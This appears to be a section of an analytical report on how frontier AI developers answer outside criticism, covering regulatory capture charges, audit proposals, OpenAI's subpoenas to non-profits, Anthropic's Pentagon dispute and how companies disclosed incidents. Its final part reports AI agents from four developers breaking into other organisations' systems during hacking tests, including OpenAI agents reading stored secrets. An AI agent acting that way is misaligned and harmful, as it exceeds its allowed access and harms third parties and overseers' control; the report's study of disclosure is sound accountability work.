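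The framework scores support much of this. US nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 per year. Stelling and colleagues found that no AI company defines acceptable risk by both the severity and the likelihood of harm. None gives a meaningful figure for how well its safeguards must work, such as how often users may get around a filter.

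Critics of this kind also distrust limited releases. When Anthropic released its Mythos model in April 2026 only to a small number of trusted organisations, the company itself supplied most of the evidence that the model was too dangerous for everyone else. Independent researchers cannot check such a claim without access to the model, which the company has denied them. The claim also promotes the product as powerful. One panel member used the term "safety-washing", arguing that for the largest risks one company's product is hardly safer than another's.

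Their most serious example concerns a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said afterward that he did not know how the US military had used Claude, and that the use didn't violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Critics can say that a company preparing in detail for a future AI takeover should at least know whether its current product helped to choose a target.

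There are good replies to parts of this criticism. Regulators can estimate the probability of a reactor accident because engineers have decades of data about pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on a model pursuing its own goals, so a precise probability would be misleading. But this excuse is much weaker for a chemical weapons filter, which a company can attack thousands of times to measure how often it fails. The limited release of Mythos also cost Anthropic revenue and gave defenders time to fix the security holes the model had found.

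The companies founded on safety also do better on present harms than Meta and xAI. Meta got a D- after a $375 million jury verdict over children's safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got only a C, partly because of lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' suicides. Anthropic got a B-, perhaps partly because it sells mostly to businesses and has fewer lonely teenage users than ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute says its assessment in this domain probably understates the harm, because it relies on standard tests and documented incidents.

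### Opponents of regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting a regulator to serve the interests of the industry it regulates. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described his fear of the technology. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups.

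Sacks's case could hold even if Anthropic is sincere, because people who believe they are protecting the public may not notice that the rules they want also benefit them. A company that already employs a large safety staff and publishes a framework loses little when the law requires both, while a new competitor has to pay for them from scratch. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to do much of what Anthropic was already doing. Limits on the speed of development would also tend to preserve the current ranking of developers, with Anthropic near the top.

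The main reply to Sacks is that most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore costs OpenAI, Google and Meta more than any start-up. That is still a commercial advantage for Anthropic, but not the one Sacks described. OpenAI, which also warns about catastrophe, opposed SB 53, and the index panel noted OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws. If warning about AI were mainly a way of getting favourable laws, OpenAI should have wanted SB 53 too.

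Anthropic also lost control of its products because of its warnings. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, within days of its public release. The government lifted its restrictions at the end of the month. The suspension doesn't prove good faith, since an attempt at regulatory capture can fail. But a company that frightened officials only for commercial gain would have learned that they can block its sales.

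### Observers who think the self-image is useful

In *Anthropic Against Itself*, written in late 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks the critics misjudge Anthropic's motives but are right about one problem. He writes that someone who believed in the promise of advanced AI and worried about its risks would probably act about as Anthropic does. On the charge of fearmongering, he points out that anyone who truly believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for rules, and so has no need to exaggerate.

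Leicht especially values Anthropic as a source of facts. Somebody has to notice when AI nearly causes a disaster and explain convincingly what happened. Outsiders often can't, because the evidence is in a company's private records and the most capable models may never be released. A developer also normally loses by admitting that its product is dangerous, so people have a reason to believe it when it does. Leicht's example is Anthropic's report on a spying campaign that hackers had run through its coding tool.

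But Anthropic also campaigns for particular laws and has kept more distance from the Trump administration than its competitors have. Opponents therefore discount its findings, since alarming findings help its politics. That tempts the company to compensate by publishing even more alarming ones, whether or not it has ever exaggerated. Leicht thinks it should give up some of its political role to protect its credibility, because other people can lobby but few can report from inside a leading developer.

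The extinction critics think Anthropic's reputation for care makes people trust it too much, while Leicht fears that people will stop trusting it when it has something true to say. Both could be right, since sympathetic legislators may trust it too easily and hostile ones may not trust it at all.

Leicht wrote that Anthropic hadn't yet lost government contracts over its distance from the administration. In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This supports his view that the company will act on its values when doing so is expensive. The refusal doesn't address the panel members' criticism of the military work that Anthropic had been willing to do.

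### Disagreements about facts and about what "safe" means

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers could count how many of the security holes that Mythos found were fixed before a competitor released a similar model, which would show whether the limited release helped. They could ask Anthropic's recruits what other job offers they had. Economists could measure what SB 53 costs companies of different sizes. If outside testers with full access repeatedly got the same results as a developer's own staff, the present-harms critics would have less reason to call the evidence weak.

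The chance that AI causes human extinction is also a factual question, but nobody can measure it in time for the answer to matter. Different guesses about that chance probably explain much of the disagreement between Adler's colleagues and Anthropic's defenders, as they did in the dispute over Anthropic's governance.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because people mean different things by "safe". Anthropic often defends itself as safer than its competitors, and the grades support that claim. Khlaaf uses the word to mean that a system meets a standard set by someone other than its maker. Many people who fear extinction consider a model safe only if its developer can show that it won't escape human control. Sacks would presumably consider a country unsafe if it lost its lead in AI to China, however cautious its companies were.

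The Minab strike shows most clearly how a critic's standard of safety can differ from a developer's. If an inquiry established that Claude had helped sort targets and that an officer had approved the strike, the strike would not have crossed Amodei's red lines, because a human made the decision. A critic could accept all of those findings and still think a system is unsafe if it helps people make deadly mistakes faster.

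### Proposals for independent auditing

Critics who disagree on most other issues often agree that companies shouldn't assess their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes a system in which outside experts would check developers' safety claims using confidential information. Its co-authors include Adler, two SaferAI researchers and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's plan for AI and is sceptical of heavy regulation. Few documents on AI safety have such a varied group of co-authors, though they don't necessarily all endorse every claim.

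The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally, its protection against theft and how it makes safety decisions. They would cover addiction to AI and self-harm as well as weapons and misbehaving models, so the proposal covers much of what both the extinction critics and the present-harms critics worry about. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- AAL-1 is the best that outside assessors do now, and relies heavily on information from the company. The authors recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers.
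- AAL-2 requires more confidential access and less trust in the company's statements. They want the leading companies to reach it soon.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet possible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, despite the redactions. Under the proposal, the public might still get a redacted version, but the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full one. Anthropic's directors, and any regulator that received it, could then judge whether the redactions protected the public or the company.

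It is hard to pay for audits without compromising the auditors' independence. Financial auditors get their fees from the companies they inspect, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and members of the index panel thought that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind compromised some of the companies' outside testers. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They suggest that a non-profit supervise the auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

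Some legislators have started to require independent audits, as Illinois did by passing SB 315. The index panel warned that the law would matter only if the state enforced it rigorously. The value of an audit also depends on what auditors compare a company with. Brundage and colleagues suggest its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. A developer with a loose policy could easily pass the first comparison, and if all its competitors had loose policies too, the third wouldn't be much harder.

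## How developers answer outside criticism and disclose incidents

Until outside audits become routine, critics who find fault with an AI developer depend on the developer for an answer. Companies usually answer in one or more of these ways:

- They concede the point and change what they do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 when they released former staff from non-disparagement clauses.
- They dispute the facts. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and a spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".
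- They point to competitors that behave worse, or to their own good conduct on some other matter.
- They question the critic's motives.
- They take the dispute to courts or politicians.

Some answers are harder to classify. McCandlish, for example, conceded that redacting METR's report had a drawback but kept the redactions. Companies can give any of these answers honestly, so the test is whether they also addressed the claim and then changed anything that outsiders can check.

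### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On 19 August 2025 OpenAI sent a process server to Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies and had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. He had organised an open letter asking OpenAI to explain its planned restructuring, and more than 10,000 people had signed it.

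OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised its restructuring, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). They included the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time and wanted to know whether he or another competitor was behind these groups.

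Nathan Calvin of Encode, which then had three full-time employees, received his subpoena from a sheriff's deputy as he sat down to dinner. He kept quiet about it until California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed SB 53, a law Encode had worked on. On 10 October he accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

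Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the same day. He called subpoenas a routine step in a lawsuit and noted that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing who funded it. He also published the nine requests OpenAI had sent. Most concerned Musk or Meta, but at least three did not depend on any link to either. Those three asked for all of Encode's funding sources, everything it held about OpenAI's governance, and everything about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

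Kwon replied that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had never opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to fit it to other standards. But on 11 August, the month it served the subpoenas, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter about the bill (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). According to Goldman, OpenAI wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI was therefore demanding its opponents' private messages about a bill while lobbying to weaken it.

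The blogger behind thezvi reproduces the exchange at length in *OpenAI #15*. He opposes the restructuring and is scathing about Kwon, but does not fault OpenAI for asking about donations from Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the non-profits' legal fees. A judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's attempt to buy the company wrote in August that the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery".

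Encode refused to hand over anything to OpenAI and heard nothing more. Johnston also avoided handing over most of what OpenAI wanted, but insurers then refused to cover the Midas Project, his one-man organisation, at least one of them because of the dispute.

The San Francisco Foundation, a charity and critic of OpenAI, met the company's representatives to ask about the restructuring. Its chief impact officer says they did not answer the questions. Months later, OpenAI subpoenaed the foundation too.

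Part of Kwon's explanation bears on the effect of a safety-focused self-image. He found it suspicious that "a safety policy organization" would "side with Elon". This would not have surprised people who doubted that the restructuring served OpenAI's mission, because Musk's lawsuit was one of the few ways to stop the restructuring. But someone who was sure that OpenAI was the careful company might well conclude that a safety group opposing it was working for somebody else. This is only one executive's remark during a lawsuit, and any company might have been as aggressive when a restructuring worth a great deal of money still needed the approval of two attorneys general.

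The same self-image also produced the sharpest criticism from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, began a public post by noting the possible risk to his whole career. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but wrote that it must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He would have had much less to appeal to at a company without a mission.

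Kwon didn't apologise, and he said that the document-gathering stage of the case was over. Ten months later, after its agents had attacked other companies' systems, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 and cited its own public support for the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had moved towards its critics' position, but the incidents explain the change better than the criticism does.

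### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose what part governments and other outsiders played in testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, described the release as an apparent breach of those promises.

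Google had already given its reason on 3 April, when Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had done its safety tests, and that the card would come with the finished product. But Google had opened the model to all its free users days before. It published a short card 22 days after the release and added a 17-page document with actual test results on 28 April.

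On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". The signatories, who now number 63, asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests.

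A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI", the British government's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Most readers would have assumed that the institute had tested the model before its public release, but Google told TIME that it had given the institute the model only afterward. The statement was accurate but misleading, and the public learned about the timing only because a journalist asked.

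Google also told TIME the names of three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. That met part of the parliamentarians' third request, five months after the release. Neither published reply included a timetable or a new definition of deployment.

Google did little more than dispute the facts. It didn't attack PauseAI or mention its competitors, although the comparison would have helped it. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February without a safety report and published one 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and xAI, which released Grok 4 in July, had published nothing on it by the end of August. PauseAI UK's director said his group had picked Google because DeepMind's headquarters were nearby. OpenAI's claim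 to special caution had not led it to publish safety reports more promptly than Google.

### Anthropic's answer to the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks made his charge against Anthropic on 14 October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He questioned the company's motives, much as Kwon had questioned Encode's four days earlier. A week later, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied to "inaccurate claims" without naming Sacks. He addressed the substance of the claim that Anthropic was hurting start-ups, writing that the company had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and that tens of thousands of start-ups were its customers. He didn't question Sacks's motives in return.

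Much of the rest was reassurance. Amodei listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a two-year agreement with the military worth up to $200 million, as well as its praise for President Trump's AI plan and its hiring of Republicans. He also wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that studies had rated many other providers' models as more politically biased. The business schools that Elsbach and Kramer studied similarly answered a bad ranking by stressing qualities it had left out. Amodei's comparison on bias was relevant, because some critics had called Anthropic's models uniquely biased. Kwon had less justification for a similar comparison when he answered a complaint about subpoenas by noting that OpenAI was one of the few labs to let government institutes test its models.

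Sacks had objected to Anthropic's talk of danger. In his statement, Amodei wrote of risks only in general terms, without mentioning catastrophe, and quoted Vice President Vance on maximising the good and minimising the bad. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* read the statement as an attempt to placate the administration. If Anthropic were exaggerating danger to win regulation, it would have had a reason to repeat its warnings in the statement. Instead, it said less about danger when warnings could hurt the company. That may have been sensible, but it matters to people who rely on Anthropic to report danger frankly.

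Anthropic changed none of its policies in response. It kept supporting SB 53 and a national standard, and Amodei travelled to Washington to repair relations, as Semafor reported. In August 2026 Sacks repeated the accusation and called Amodei's approach "hubristic", according to Fortune (2026).

### The dispute over military use

Amodei had also written in October that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". The US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tested this commitment within months, when it renegotiated its contract with Anthropic and wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

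Most critics in this report want developers to be more careful, but the US government wanted Anthropic to be less careful, and it could do far more damage than a non-profit. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business.

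Anthropic kept its two limits and sued. Later in March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She quoted the department's own records, which complained of Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", and called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*.

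Lin's order covered only one of the two statutes the department had relied on (law firm A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*). A federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge to the other and on 8 April declined to suspend the label, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

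On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic again, in a final judgment rather than a temporary order. She found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). By then the government had submitted the documents meant to justify its actions, and Lin called that record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

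The ruling's practical effect is smaller than its legal one. After the department lost in court, Emil Michael, one of its undersecretaries, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. Lin also can't make the department buy Claude. Michael had said in June that its move away from Anthropic's products was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk.

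This is the clearest case of Anthropic losing business over a limit it had set itself. How much the choice proves depends on what its leaders expected. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the $7 billion annual revenue rate that Amodei had reported in October, so Anthropic could afford to refuse it. The blacklist was a much larger threat, and Anthropic told the courts it could lose billions of dollars. If its leaders foresaw the blacklist, they took a serious risk on principle. Otherwise, they knowingly gave up only a small contract, although they still held to the limits after they were blacklisted and knew how much they could lose.

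Anthropic's new scaling policy, which dropped the general promise to pause, took effect three days before the government's first move. In one week, the company gave up a restriction that might have made it lose its lead over competitors and defended two others that lost it a customer. Those two limits are also short and specific, and staff, journalists and the customer would all have known if Anthropic had abandoned them.

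Both OpenAI and Anthropic responded to opponents with legal action. OpenAI made small charities pay to defend themselves, including some that had no part in Musk's case. Anthropic asked a judge to lift a government punishment, which required it to present its evidence in public.

### Disclosing the break-ins of 2026

In 2026 four developers admitted that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests of the models' hacking ability. These disclosures can be compared more directly than the disputes because the companies faced similar embarrassment within about two months of each other.

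OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from end to end, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that its own agents were responsible.

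Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* sets out the rest of the sequence. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face for help cleaning up after the attack, and learned from the reply that the two incidents were the same. It told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Tom's Hardware also counts ten days until OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were responsible.

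The title of OpenAI's (2026) announcement described the two companies as "partnering" to address the incident. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the announcement first described OpenAI's security team discovering the unusual activity, then Hugging Face's team detecting and stopping it on their side. Each part may be true, but the order flatters OpenAI, because Hugging Face had been first by about a week. Hugging Face didn't seem to hold this against OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

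By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a detailed report, while OpenAI had provided seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full account, a 37-page report, on 26 August. In it, the company was frank about some humiliating details, including that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

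METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that includes the attack and much of what led to it. But the first signs of trouble came earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The reviewers could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but their assignment largely excluded the question most embarrassing to management, which was why nobody acted on the warnings. OpenAI invited more scrutiny than it had to but also limited the scope of that scrutiny, much as Anthropic did with METR's report on its acceleration.

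Less is known about the other companies. *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, from the television station KTVU, lists the incidents but not the dates when Anthropic, Meta or Google first learned of them or told the affected organisations. The Turkish news agency Anadolu dated Anthropic's earliest tests to April.

| Developer and target | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who came first |
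|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Not given | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | Not given | By 5 August | Not given | 5 August | Meta, so far as KTVU reports |
| Google: three companies | May | By 18 September | Not given | 18 September | A journalist |

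Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs and declined to name the three organisations. Meta attributed its case to a set-up mistake in a test run by Irregular, a security start-up. Google disclosed its three break-ins four months after they happened, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

Outsiders were also the first to report an incident whose link to OpenAI is less certain. On 28 September the research lab Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled earlier activity it had traced to the company's agents.

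### Did the safety-focused developers disclose sooner?

The delay between an incident and its disclosure is a poor measure here. OpenAI's ten days look much better than Google's four months or Anthropic's three, but OpenAI's victim had noticed and gone to the police. When victims don't notice, a company can delay disclosure indefinitely, and the public learns only of the cases that the company or a journalist reveals.

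The order of disclosure is weak evidence that a safety-focused self-image makes a company quicker to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies founded on fear of AI, disclosed first and second, followed by Meta and then Google. If the order were random, those two would come first one time in six. OpenAI also had little choice, since keeping quiet after 20 July would have meant hiding the culprit from a victim that was already working with investigators. If OpenAI is left out, Anthropic still disclosed first, but that would happen by chance one time in three.

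Anthropic's disclosure is still the best evidence that a safety-focused self-image helps. Nobody outside the company appears to have been asking about its break-ins, and it read through 141,000 test runs, a review likely to turn up something unwelcome. But it announced the break-ins nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, when an admission was less damaging than it would have been a month before. By then the problem clearly wasn't limited to one developer, and a company that stayed silent risked a worse story later. SB 53 also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state of California, which gave all four developers a reason to come forward that was unrelated to their founding beliefs.

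Meta had the same reasons and disclosed six days after Anthropic, though it had no reputation for special caution to protect. If the *Journal* had contacted Meta before 5 August, the table would show a sharp contrast between safety-focused developers and the rest. If it had contacted Anthropic in July, the table would show no contrast. The conclusion shouldn't depend so heavily on when one newspaper contacted a company. xAI doesn't appear in KTVU's list, which may mean that its models stayed within their intended limits or that nobody checked.

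OpenAI made the most corrections. It commissioned outside reviewers, paused some of its training and asked for stricter laws. But its incident was also the most serious and the hardest to deny, so any company might have done as much. Anthropic's delay to its next training run doesn't count as a correction of the break-ins, because Amodei said no incident had led to it.

Google is hard to fit into any simple theory. DeepMind's founders worried about AI before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, but Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins only after a journalist asked, just as it had earlier with the date on which the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large parent company with a cautious press office could explain both episodes, and so could the dilution of DeepMind's founding beliefs after Google bought it. Neither episode gives a way to distinguish the two explanations.

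Adding more companies to the comparison wouldn't solve the problem quickly. If six developers had break-ins to disclose and the three safety-focused ones all came forward before the others, this order would still occur by chance one time in 20. Publishing the missing dates would help more. For each incident, a company could give the days its staff first noticed, told the victim and told the state, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Outsiders could then compare how long each company kept a problem to itself when nobody else knew about it.
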